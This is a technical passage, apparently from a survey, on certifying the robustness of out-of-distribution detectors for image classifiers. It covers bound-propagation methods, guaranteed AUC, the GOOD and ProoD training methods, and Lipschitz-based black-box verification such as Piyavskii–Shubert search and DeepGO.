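for any $c$. The upper line overshoots by up to $(u-l)^2/4$, and the errors add up across features. With 512 features and intervals one unit wide, the total error can reach 128. A typical ID image has a squared distance of about 512 in these units, because each rescaled feature has a variance of 1. The encoding is simple, but the bound weakens quickly as the intervals widen.

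Nearest-neighbour detectors store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image's features to the closest or $k$-th closest stored point. Once a verifier has an interval for each feature, a short formula gives the smallest possible distance to each stored point. The $k$-th smallest of these minimum distances is a valid lower bound on the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 512 features, this takes only about 26 million simple operations. An exact encoding would be much harder, since the verifier would have to determine which of the 50,000 points can be the nearest.

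ODIN is the most awkward of the common scores to certify. It moves every pixel by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability, then computes MSP on the new image with the logits divided by a temperature. The direction is the sign of a gradient, which jumps when the gradient crosses zero. These jumps also break the Lipschitz continuity that a black-box verifier normally assumes. A white-box verifier can avoid them by bounding the same temperature-scaled MSP over a larger ball. ODIN moves each pixel by at most $\eta$, so every image it scores lies within $\epsilon + \eta$ of the original, and a bound over this larger ball also holds for ODIN. For the OOD property, this should loosen the bound only slightly, because ODIN's step already raises the confidence, as an attacker would. The bound is looser for the ID property, since it also covers steps that lower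 the confidence, which ODIN would not take.

The claim in the abstract is therefore too strong. Researchers had published certificates for an MSP detector by 2020, in a paper that Zhang et al. cite. However, a tool that accepts only plain layers does need additions to handle some scores, and nothing above shows that the bounds stay useful on a large network.

### Turning a rotation into linear constraints

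Vood deals with natural perturbations, which also need translation before a white-box verifier can use them. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that bounds each pixel by linear functions of the transformation's parameters. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method of the same kind in detail.

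To find the value of one pixel in a rotated image, the computer rotates that pixel's position back into the original image. The position usually falls between pixel centres, so the computer interpolates between the neighbouring pixels. As the angle $\theta$ varies, the pixel's value follows a curve $G(\theta)$, and the verifier needs a line below this curve and a line above it. For the lower line, the method works as follows:

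1. It computes $G$ at a number of sampled angles and fits a line close to the samples.
2. Between samples, the curve could dip below the line. Let $J(\theta)$ be the height of the line minus $G(\theta)$, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast $J$ can change. Between two angles $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, $J$ is at most $\tfrac12\big(J(\theta_0) + J(\theta_1)\big) + \tfrac12 L\,|\theta_1 - \theta_0|$. If this exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a chosen tolerance, the method splits the interval and checks again.
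3. It lowers the line by the largest violation found plus the tolerance, which makes the line sound.

As an example of the second step, suppose the line is 0.02 below the curve at one angle and 0.04 below it one degree further, and $J$ changes by at most 0.1 per degree. The violation between these angles is then at most $-0.03 + 0.05 = 0.02$.

Vood also uses Lipschitz optimisation, but it must estimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole detector. The white-box method needs the constant only for the image transformation, whose formula is known, so it can derive a valid limit. The verifier then treats the angle as the network's only input and propagates its bounds back to the angle.

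The bounds are loose mainly because the curves aren't straight. Suppose a thin white line sweeps across a pixel as the image turns from −10 to 10 degrees, so that the pixel's value, $G(\theta) = 1 - |\theta|/10$, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The best single lower line is 0 everywhere, and any single upper line must be at least 1 at the middle. Durand and colleagues use several lines at once, taking the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper ones. Here, two upper lines match the curve exactly, but no combination of lower lines improves on 0, because the highest of several lines can only bend upwards. Splitting the range at 0 degrees makes both bounds exact.

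The dependency problem also arises between pixels. At a given angle, the verifier allows one pixel to be at its upper line while its neighbour is at its lower line, so it has to certify a small box of pixel values around every rotated image. Franco ran DeepG with 1,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that tolerance alone can loosen each bound by two and a half of the 256 brightness levels. The tests covered rotations of up to 5 degrees and used few intervals because each one took a long time to compute.

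Newer work covers more transformations. Durand and colleagues handle camera movements around a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway, and report a speedup of up to 89% and bounds 7% tighter than an earlier method. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* presents VeriS, which encodes a perturbation as a small subnetwork and joins it to the original network so that a standard verifier can check the combined network. This suits changes that are linear in their parameters. For example, changing the contrast and brightness of a fixed image $x$ gives $x' = (1+c)x + b$, which is linear in $c$ and $b$, so a single affine layer reproduces it exactly. All these constraints describe only the input image, so an engineer could combine them with any of the score bounds above.

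### Guaranteed AUC

The published certificates for OOD detectors mostly concern pixel balls around OOD images, and researchers summarise them with the guaranteed AUC. It is the AUROC from the attack experiments (AUC for short), except that each OOD image $z$ receives a certified upper bound $\overline{S}(z)$ on its score over the whole perturbation set:

$$\text{GAUC} = \Pr\big(S(x) > \overline{S}(z)\big).$$

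The ID images $x$ stay unperturbed. Suppose three ID images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images have 0.3 and 0.5. Every ID image has a higher confidence than every OOD image, so the AUC is 1. If the certified upper bounds for the OOD images are 0.7 and 0.95, the ID confidence exceeds the OOD bound in only two of the six ID-OOD pairs, and the guaranteed AUC is 0.33.

The adversarial AUC uses the highest score that an attack finds for each OOD image. The attack may miss the true maximum, and the certified bound may exceed it, so

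$$\text{guaranteed AUC} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case AUC} \;\le\; \text{adversarial AUC}.$$

A small gap between the guaranteed AUC and the AUC under attack means that the verifier and the attack have almost determined the worst case. A guaranteed AUC of 0 usually means that the verifier could not rule out near-total confidence on any of the OOD images. A guaranteed AUC of 0.5 does not show that a detector is useful, because one that ignored the image and gave it a fixed random score would reach 0.5 with a perfect guarantee. The guaranteed AUC is therefore informative only alongside the ordinary AUC.

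### GOOD: training for a low confidence bound

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained the first detectors with useful certificates around realistic OOD images. An earlier method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds density models of the ID and OOD data to the classifier. It guarantees that confidence falls to the minimum far from the training data, and it bounds confidence within balls around uniform noise, where the balls are defined by a variant of Euclidean distance. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CCU on $\ell_\infty$ balls, its guaranteed AUC was 0 on every OOD dataset.

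Their own method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses IBP to compute the limits $U_{kl}$ on the logit differences, and so the upper bound on MSP derived above. It then trains the network to make this bound small for OOD images. Minimising the bound directly was numerically infeasible, because the limits are enormous early in training. The team therefore simplified it. The sum in the denominator is at least $K$ times its smallest term, so

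$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x') \le U - \log K, \qquad U = \max_{k,l} U_{kl}.$$

The training loss for an OOD image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CUB}} = \log\left(\frac{U^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

The logarithm keeps the loss manageable when $U$ is large, and the loss behaves like $U^2/2$ when $U$ is small. If $U$ reaches 0, all logits are equal throughout the ball and the confidence is exactly $1/K$, the lowest possible value. The full objective adds this loss, weighted by $\kappa$, to the usual classification loss on ID images. The team slowly raised both $\kappa$ and the radius to keep training stable.

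The ID datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. For training OOD images, the team drew 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. They tested on OOD datasets not used in training. Their attack ran 500 gradient steps from each of five starting points. They also used attacks transferred from other models, because a network trained to be flat around OOD images may have no gradient to follow there.

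On CIFAR-10, the full method (GOOD₁₀₀) made ordinary detection worse. The 80 Million Tiny Images collection still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and a network can guarantee low confidence on those only by lowering its confidence on real ID images too. GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case loss to the 80% of OOD images in each batch with the lowest confidence bounds. For the rest, it penalises only the confidence on the unaltered image.

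The table compares GOOD with Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on OOD images but does not account for perturbations.

| ID data and radius | OOD test data | Method | ID accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST (clothing) | Outlier Exposure | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0 |
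| | | GOOD₁₀₀ | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EMNIST (letters) | Outlier Exposure | 99.4% | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0 |
| | | GOOD₁₀₀ | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| | | GOOD₁₀₀ | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | | GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
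| | | GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The SVHN result is excellent because almost every CIFAR-10 image gets a lower confidence than almost every house number, even in the worst case. Training for certificates lowers performance much more on CIFAR-10, where GOOD₁₀₀ has a guaranteed AUC of only 0.542 and an ordinary AUC below the 0.843 of a classifier with no special training. GOOD₈₀ is a better compromise. Its guaranteed AUC of 0.423 exceeds Outlier Exposure's 0.110 under attack, so it is provably better than Outlier Exposure in the worst case. For letters, the true worst-case AUC of GOOD₁₀₀ could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538, a range too wide to be informative.

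The certificates reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a network of the same design. Certified training for the classifier's label reduces it far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained with IBP to be robust around ID images at a radius of 2/255. A plausible reason is that GOOD needs flat outputs only around OOD images, so the network can still have sharp boundaries between classes elsewhere.

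GOOD also uses fairly shallow networks to keep the IBP bounds tight, and these are less accurate than newer designs. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-10 with a different collection of OOD images. It classified 87.4% of test images correctly, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Their attempts to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 never reached 25% accuracy.

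### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

Meinke and colleagues avoided this loss with ProoD, which leaves the classifier uncertified. They train a small second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $p(i|x)$ that an image is ID. The final output mixes the classifier's probabilities $p(y|x,i)$ with a uniform distribution:

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i|x)\big).$$

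The classifier's probability can never exceed 1. Using this limit gives a bound that depends only on the discriminator:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} p(y|x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{x' \in B(x)} p(i|x').$$

With ten classes, certifying that $p(i|x')$ stays below 0.2 guarantees that the final confidence stays below 0.28, even if the attacker fully controls the classifier's output. The classifier can therefore be a network of any type or depth.

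The discriminator has only five layers besides pooling. Its training loss uses the ordinary output for ID images and, for OOD images, the IBP upper bound on the output within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01. This loss needs a bound on only one output, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes, so training is more stable and the method can handle more classes. Meinke's team then freezes the discriminator and trains the classifier through the mixed output, with Outlier Exposure.

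A constant $\Delta$, added to the discriminator's output before the sigmoid, controls how much the final detector relies on the discriminator. Training treats ID and OOD images as equally common, and the resulting discriminator gives many ID images a low $p(i|x)$, which hurts ordinary detection. The team corrects this with a positive $\Delta$, which multiplies the odds of "ID" by $e^{\Delta}$ but also raises the certified bounds. With $\Delta = 3$, the odds grow twentyfold, so a bound of 0.2 on $p(i|x')$ becomes 0.83, and the bound on the final confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85. The team tried shifts from 0 to 6 on the training OOD data. Among those that beat Outlier Exposure on clean images, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC.

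The results for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data and a radius of 0.01, show the effect:

| Detector | ID accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀, retrained | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, retrained | 87.0% | 0.626 | 0.363 | 0.349 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | none | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
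| ProoD, with Δ = 3 | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy in these tests. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary classifier. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains high-resolution photographs of nine types of animal, it reached 97.3%, compared with 96.3%. Its guaranteed AUC varied more. On Restricted ImageNet, it was 0.575 for flowers and 0.674 for aircraft, but with CIFAR-100 as ID data it was at most 0.225 on any of the four OOD collections.

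ProoD's guaranteed AUC is within 0.014 of its adversarial AUC on every OOD collection, so no attack could lower the adversarial AUC by more than that. A more elaborate verifier would therefore add very little. Although IBP gives the loosest bounds of the main white-box methods, the certified training has made the discriminator easy to bound.

Certificates also guard against overestimating robustness because of weak attacks. ACET, a method that trains on attacked OOD images, had an adversarial AUC of 0.745 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked it. In the later comparison, which used the same radius but a different architecture and other training data, its adversarial AUC was 0.040. Meinke and colleagues found that the same training procedure sometimes produced almost no robustness.

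ProoD's guarantees are of doubtful practical use. Franco objects that most of the guaranteed values are below 50%. A more serious limitation arises at a fixed threshold, which every deployed detector needs. Meinke and colleagues found that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, neither ProoD nor any other method they compared could give a non-trivial guarantee on the share of perturbed OOD images accepted. ProoD also certifies nothing about perturbed ID images, which Meinke and colleagues left out deliberately because robustness on ID data usually reduces accuracy.

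### Detectors without certified training

GOOD and ProoD work because their designers trained the networks for IBP. Certifying an existing detector requires a tighter verifier, and Meinke and colleagues point to *Make Sure You're Unsure* as the work on this problem. Most of its OOD experiments use Bayesian networks, which draw their weights from a distribution, or dropout networks, which switch off random neurons. Both average their softmax probabilities over many draws, so the certificate bounds the average probability.

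The method drops the requirement that a layer's input must equal the previous layer's output and instead penalizes any mismatch, so each layer becomes a separate problem. For any choice of penalties, the sum of the separate maxima is an upper bound on the true maximum, and the method adjusts the penalties to lower this bound. A specialized algorithm handles the softmax in time proportional to $3^K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, $3^K$ is 59,049, and a cluster of processors can finish the computation in milliseconds, but for the thousand classes of ImageNet, $3^{1000}$ is too large for the computation to be feasible.

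On a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, bound propagation alone gave a guaranteed AUC of 0. The new method raised it to 0.295, while the adversarial AUC was 0.674. The median time per image was about seven minutes, most of it spent on the initial bound propagation. On a smaller dropout network for digits, with letters as OOD data, the guaranteed AUC fell from 0.298 at a radius of 0.01 to 0.031 at a radius of 0.05.

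The CIFAR-10 radius was only 0.001, which weakens the result considerably. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level (1/255, or about 0.004), so the ball contains no other image with the usual 256 levels. GOOD₈₀ had a higher guaranteed AUC, 0.423, on the same pair of datasets at ten times the radius.

The same work also verified an ordinary network without random weights, trained on digits, under a weaker attack in which the perturbation is random noise that is independent across pixels, averages to zero and never exceeds 0.04. Allowing for the worst noise pattern within this limit gave a guaranteed AUC of 0.054. Using the information about the noise distribution raised it to 0.232 but increased the time from 228 seconds to nearly 1,000. The guarantee covers the average confidence under such noise, so an individual noisy image may still get a high score.

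### Certified labels far from the training data

When a detector cannot be certified, a certificate for the classifier's label might serve instead, if the network's answer is stable only for familiar inputs. Franco found some support for this on familiar images, where requiring a modest certified radius removed about 75% of the misclassified test images but only about 11% of the correctly classified ones.

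Far from the training data, the theory fails. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each of them. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Let $v_k$ and $a_k$ be the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. The lead of class $k$ over class $t$ is then

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_t(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_t)^{\top}x + a_k - a_t.$$

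Changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce this lead by at most $\epsilon\,\|v_k - v_t\|_1$, as long as the changed input stays in the region. For the top class, the lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the certified radius grows with it, so the label becomes easier to certify as the input moves further from the training data. Franco proves that this happens for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

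ProoD prevents confidence from growing as the input moves away from the training data by allowing only negative weights in the discriminator's last layer. The ReLU outputs that feed this layer grow with that distance, so, under a mild condition on the network, $p(i|x)$ falls towards 0 and the final confidence towards $1/K$. The label can still be certifiable, because mixing with a uniform distribution does not change which class has the highest probability.

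Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so real images cannot move infinitely far away, and Franco acknowledges that the theorem's setting is unlikely in practice. The experiments therefore used real OOD images and treated the certified radius as a detection score, with a larger radius suggesting that an image is ID. On a small convolutional network trained on digits, the certified radius detected letters about as well as MSP did, with an AUC of 0.819 against 0.793, although the Mahalanobis score reached 0.914. On a traffic-sign network trained with Outlier Exposure, the certified radius had an AUC of only 0.189 for CIFAR-10 images, while MSP had 0.979. The certified radii tended to be larger for the OOD images than for real traffic signs. Franco suggests that Outlier Exposure makes the network's output more stable around OOD images, which keeps the confidence low but also makes the label easy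 to certify.

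## What queries alone can prove: bounds from a Lipschitz constant

A black-box verifier has only a finite list of inputs and the detector's score for each. Suppose an engineer rotates an ID photograph from −10 to 10 degrees in one-degree steps, and all 21 scores are at least 0.80, against a threshold of 0.70. Between those angles, the detector's score might stay at or above 0.80, or it might drop to 0.10 at 3.5 degrees. The verifier gets the same 21 scores in both cases, so it must reach the same verdict, and "certified" would be wrong in the second case.

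Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) make the same argument about algorithms that search for a maximum in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*. Their counterexample is a function that is zero everywhere except for one spike. For any stopping rule, some spike is narrow enough to fall between the algorithm's queries and tall enough to make its answer wrong. An algorithm therefore cannot stop by itself with a guaranteed answer unless it is given information in advance about how fast the function can change.

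### How many queries a Lipschitz constant requires

A Lipschitz constant supplies this information. It is a number $L$ such that the score never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. A query at $\theta$ then limits the score at every other point $\theta'$:

$$S(\theta') \ge S(\theta) - L\,\|\theta'-\theta\|.$$

A query that returns the score $s$ proves the ID property for every point within $(s-\tau)/L$ of the queried point. To cover a whole range, the verifier can divide it into cells and query the centre of each. A cell of half-width $r$ satisfies the ID property if $s - Lr \ge \tau$, and the OOD property if $s + Lr < \tau$.

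If rotations range from −10 to 10 degrees, $L = 0.02$ per degree, and the queried scores exceed the threshold by just over 0.05, each query certifies all rotations within 2.5 degrees of it. Four queries, at −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 degrees, therefore cover the whole range, each at the center of its own cell. With three parameters of this kind, there are $4^3 = 64$ cubic cells. With 3,072 parameters, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, there are $4^{3072}$ cells, which is more than $10^{1849}$.

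These counts are based on measuring distance as the largest change in any single parameter. If $L$ refers to Euclidean distance instead, the three-parameter problem needs seven cells per side, or 343 in total, because the corner of a cube is $\sqrt{3}$ times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

A cleverer choice of queries cannot reduce the count of four, as long as the score is nowhere much more than 0.05 above the threshold. Consider the angles −10, −3.33, 3.33 and 10 degrees. They are 6.67 degrees apart, and each query clears an interval only slightly wider than 5 degrees, so no query can clear two of them. With three parameters, the same argument applies to the 64 combinations of these values. If a verifier leaves any point uncleared, then the lowest score that the answers permit,

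$$\max_i \big[S(\theta_i) - L\,\|\theta - \theta_i\|\big],$$

is itself a function with Lipschitz constant $L$. It agrees with every answer and falls below the threshold at the uncleared point, so the queries have not ruled out a failure.

### Pixel balls

If the score at the original image exceeds the threshold by at least $L\epsilon$, a single query certifies the entire $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. The ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, and any two of them differ by $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel value. If no image in the ball has a margin of at least $L\epsilon$, no query can certify two corners, so the verifier needs at least $2^{3072}$ queries. Dividing the ball into smaller cells is therefore infeasible, and in practice the verifier can certify the ball only if the first query is enough.

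For a radius of 8/255 and a margin of 0.1, that requires $L$ to be at most about 3.2. Some engineers design networks to have a small constant for this reason. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of ten years of such networks, describes the advantage: the network returns a radius for each input without a separate verification algorithm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives the corresponding radius for a classifier's label,

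$$\frac{\text{margin}}{cL},$$

where the margin is the gap between the top two logits. The constant $c$ is 2 for $\ell_\infty$, because one logit can fall while the other rises, and $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$. A detector compares one score with a fixed threshold, so its radius is simply $(s-\tau)/L$. Designers of these networks normally derive $L$ from the weights, which makes the certificate white-box even though the final step takes only one query.

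### The Piyavskii–Shubert search

An even grid spends as many queries where the score is high as where it is close to the threshold. In 1972, Piyavskii and Shubert introduced a one-dimensional search that concentrates on the places where the bound is weakest. Between two neighbouring queries at $a$ and $b$, the score must stay above two straight lines, one falling from each known score with slope $L$. They meet at

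$$y = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{S(b)-S(a)}{2L}, \qquad z = \frac{S(a)+S(b)}{2} - \frac{L(b-a)}{2},$$

where $y$ is the position and $z$ the height. This is the same bound that Durand and colleagues use for the value of one pixel, but here it applies to the detector's final score. Over the whole range, the lines form a sawtooth below the score. The search queries the position of the lowest tooth, replaces that tooth with two higher ones, and repeats.

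Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and $L$ is again 0.02 per degree. The detector returns 0.80 at −10 degrees and 0.90 at 10 degrees. The lower bounds from these two queries meet at −2.5 degrees, at a score of 0.65, which is below the threshold. The search queries −2.5 degrees and gets 0.72. The lowest possible score is now 0.685, at −4.25 and −0.75 degrees. If the detector returns 0.75 at both of these angles, the lowest possible score rises to 0.7175 and the ID property holds for the whole range.

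This took five queries. The four-cell grid would have failed because the bound for its cell around −2.5 degrees would have been $0.72 - 0.05 = 0.67$. If 0.72 is the true minimum, an even grid needs cells of half-width 1 degree to guarantee success, which takes ten queries.

The search makes the most progress where the score is much higher than the bound. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) shows that a query raises the bound on its interval by half the gap between the returned score and the old bound. In the example, the first query after the endpoints returned 0.72 where the bound was 0.65, so the bound rose by 0.035.

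The search usually stops when $u - l \le \varepsilon$, where $u$ is the lowest score found so far, $l$ is the lowest point of the sawtooth, and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. The true minimum lies between $l$ and $u$. A verifier that only needs a decision can often stop sooner, with a certificate as soon as $l \ge \tau$ or a counterexample as soon as any score falls below $\tau$. If the true minimum equals $\tau$, then $l$ may approach it indefinitely without reaching it, so the tolerance is still needed to end the search, and the verdict is then "undecided".

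Bouttier and colleagues extend the method in two ways. First, they allow queries to return slightly wrong scores, for example because rounding differs between machines. If the error never exceeds a known $\alpha$, the verifier can subtract $\alpha$ from every score and remain sound. If the noise is random, as in a detector with dropout, the verifier must query each point repeatedly, and the result holds only with a stated probability. Second, they require the Lipschitz condition to hold only between the point with the lowest score and each other point, so the score may jump elsewhere. This helps little in practice, because nobody knows in advance where the lowest score is.

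### Lower bounds on the number of queries

The search adapts to the detector, but it still needs far more queries as the number of parameters grows. Bouttier and colleagues cite a proof from 1986 that no algorithm beats Piyavskii–Shubert in the worst case. With $d$ parameters, its error after $n$ queries shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many queries with one parameter, eight times as many with three, and $2^{3072}$ times as many with 3,072.

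Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, give a more precise result that depends on the function itself. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm sees only function values, not gradients. One of their motivating examples is a black-box simulation in nuclear engineering, where a safety authority may want a guarantee on the highest possible output. For a detector's lowest score $m$, their formula says that the number of queries needed to find $m$ and certify it to within $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to

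$$L^d \int_{\Theta} \frac{d\theta}{\big(S(\theta) - m + \varepsilon\big)^{d}}.$$

The lower and upper bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and by constants that depend on the number of parameters and on how far $L$ exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

A region adds more to the integral the closer its scores are to the minimum. For a single parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the integral is $1/0.05 = 20$ if the score is constant. If the score rises steadily by 0.5 across the range, the integral is about 4.8, so certification takes roughly a quarter as many queries. With three such parameters, the integral for a constant score is 8,000.

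Finding the minimum of a constant function takes one query, because every point is a minimum. But the algorithm needs about $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ queries to certify that minimum, because it has to rule out lower values everywhere else. Bachoc and colleagues point out that this is true even if the algorithm knows the function exactly, since the certificate has to be valid for every function that fits the query answers and the assumed Lipschitz constant.

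GOOD, a robust detector, is trained to keep its confidence almost constant around OOD images, which makes white-box bounds tight. A black-box verifier benefits from this only if it also has a smaller $L$. With a large $L$, it must still rule out steep changes that the detector never makes. A large distance from the threshold does help, because the verifier can then accept a larger error in its estimate of the minimum.

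An exception can occur when $L$ is exactly the score's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score is highest at the centre of a ball and falls at the maximum permitted rate in every direction. A query at the centre gives a lower bound for the whole ball. A second query at the edge returns a score equal to that bound, which proves that the bound is the minimum. But Bachoc and colleagues observe that someone who does not know a black-box function is unlikely to know its exact Lipschitz constant.

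### Searching over several parameters

With more than one parameter, each query produces a cone instead of a pair of lines, and finding the lowest point of many intersecting cones is itself hard. Bouttier and colleagues relate this problem to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space by nearest query point. Computing the diagram takes time exponential in the dimension.

Bachoc and colleagues analyse a simpler method, certified DOO, which divides the parameter space into cells. It bounds each cell using the score at its centre, splits the cell with the weakest bound, and queries the centres of the new cells. Halving every side of a three-parameter cube, for example, produces eight cells. The running time, excluding queries, grows only as $n \log n$, and the number of queries is close to the theoretical minimum given by the integral.

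Ruan and colleagues chose a nested search for their tool, DeepGO. It rewrites a minimum over several parameters as a series of minima over one parameter each:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d} S(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d) = \min_{\theta_1}\,\min_{\theta_2}\cdots\min_{\theta_d} S(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d).$$

For a rotation combined with a change in brightness, the outer search picks an angle, and the inner search finds the lowest score over all brightness levels at that angle. The outer search treats this minimum as the result of a single query. This works because the minimum, as a function of the angle, has the same Lipschitz constant as the original score. If a change in angle lowers each score by at most some amount, it lowers the minimum by at most that amount too.

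Errors from the inner searches carry over to the outer one. Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each level, so a tolerance of 0.01 at each of three levels gives a total error of at most 0.03. For the ID property, a verifier can avoid correcting for this error by passing each inner search's lower bound to the outer search, instead of the lowest score found. The outer sawtooth then always lies below the true score.

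However, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each search takes five queries, two parameters take 25 and eight take 390,625. To reduce the number of queries, DeepGO can keep all unfinished one-dimensional searches open and continue whichever looks most promising, instead of completing each inner search before returning to the outer one.

DeepGO's image experiments used digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues let only eight of the 196 pixels vary, but each could take any value from 0 to 1. They tested seven networks with between 5 and 19 layers, using an error tolerance of 0.05. For one image of a zero, the tool found that the confidence in "0" stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so changing these eight pixels could not change the label. On a different network, the confidence for an image of a nine could fall to 1.8%, and the tool returned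 the altered image that produced this value.

DeepGO is not entirely black-box, because Ruan and colleagues describe how to compute the Lipschitz constant it uses from the network's layers and weights. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepAgn, which uses the same nested search but needs only the network's outputs. DeepAgn estimates the constant by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring queries by a safety factor. The paper also proves that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are Lipschitz continuous when the input has a fixed length, because such a network is equivalent to an ordinary one with a copy of its layers for each step.

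DeepAgn can also use binary search to look for the largest safe radius. It computes the range of outputs for one radius, checks whether the label can change, and then tries a larger or smaller radius. For a detector, the check would instead compare the lowest or highest score with the threshold.

These experiments also changed only a few input values. One changed seven of the 8,000 values in a one-second audio clip, and DeepAgn reported a largest safe radius of 0.1591. Another changed six pixels in images of scanned words. The team treated changing $n$ pixels as an $n$-dimensional problem and found that the running time grows exponentially with $n$.

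The answer is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant. In one test with the constant set to 0.1, DeepAgn reported an unsafe radius as safe. Values of 1 or more gave the correct radius, but larger values took more queries.

### Space-filling curves

Vood, the verifier for OOD detectors, handles multiple parameters differently, using what Zhang et al. call space-filling Lipschitz optimisation. The idea is to draw one continuous curve through every point of the parameter space and then search along it. Zhang et al. cite Lera and Sergeyev (2010), *Lipschitz and Hölder global optimization using space-filling curves*.

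Hilbert's construction shows how this is possible in a square. The first round divides the square into four smaller squares and draws a path that visits each in turn. Each later round divides every small square into four and replaces the path with a longer one that visits all the new squares. After $k$ rounds, there are $4^k$ squares with sides of length $2^{-k}$, and each contains a fraction $4^{-k}$ of the path. In the limit, the path passes through every point. In three dimensions, the same construction uses cubes and divides each into eight.

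Let $p(t)$ be the point that the curve reaches at position $t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The verifier now has a function of one variable, $f(t) = S(p(t))$, but this function can change much faster than the original score. In the square, a step of $4^{-k}$ along the curve can move the point by about $2^{-k}$, which is the square root of the step. Lera and Sergeyev (2015), in *Deterministic global optimization using space-filling curves*, state the general result for $d$ parameters:

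$$|f(t) - f(t')| \le H\,|t-t'|^{1/d}, \qquad H = 2L\sqrt{d+3}.$$

This is a Hölder condition, which is weaker than a Lipschitz condition when the exponent is below 1. On an interval from $a$ to $b$ with a query at its midpoint $c$, it gives the lower bound

$$f(c) - H\left(\frac{b-a}{2}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The interval has to be $10^d$ times shorter to reduce the last term by a factor of ten. With three parameters, that means a thousand times as many intervals, the same increase as for a three-dimensional grid.

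The curve can even increase the number of queries. Scaling the earlier three-parameter problem so that each parameter runs from 0 to 1 gives $L = 0.4$ in Euclidean distance. With the same margin of 0.05, cubes need 343 queries, while equal intervals along the curve need about 30,100 because $H$ has to allow for the worst possible bend everywhere. Adaptive refinement reduces both numbers.

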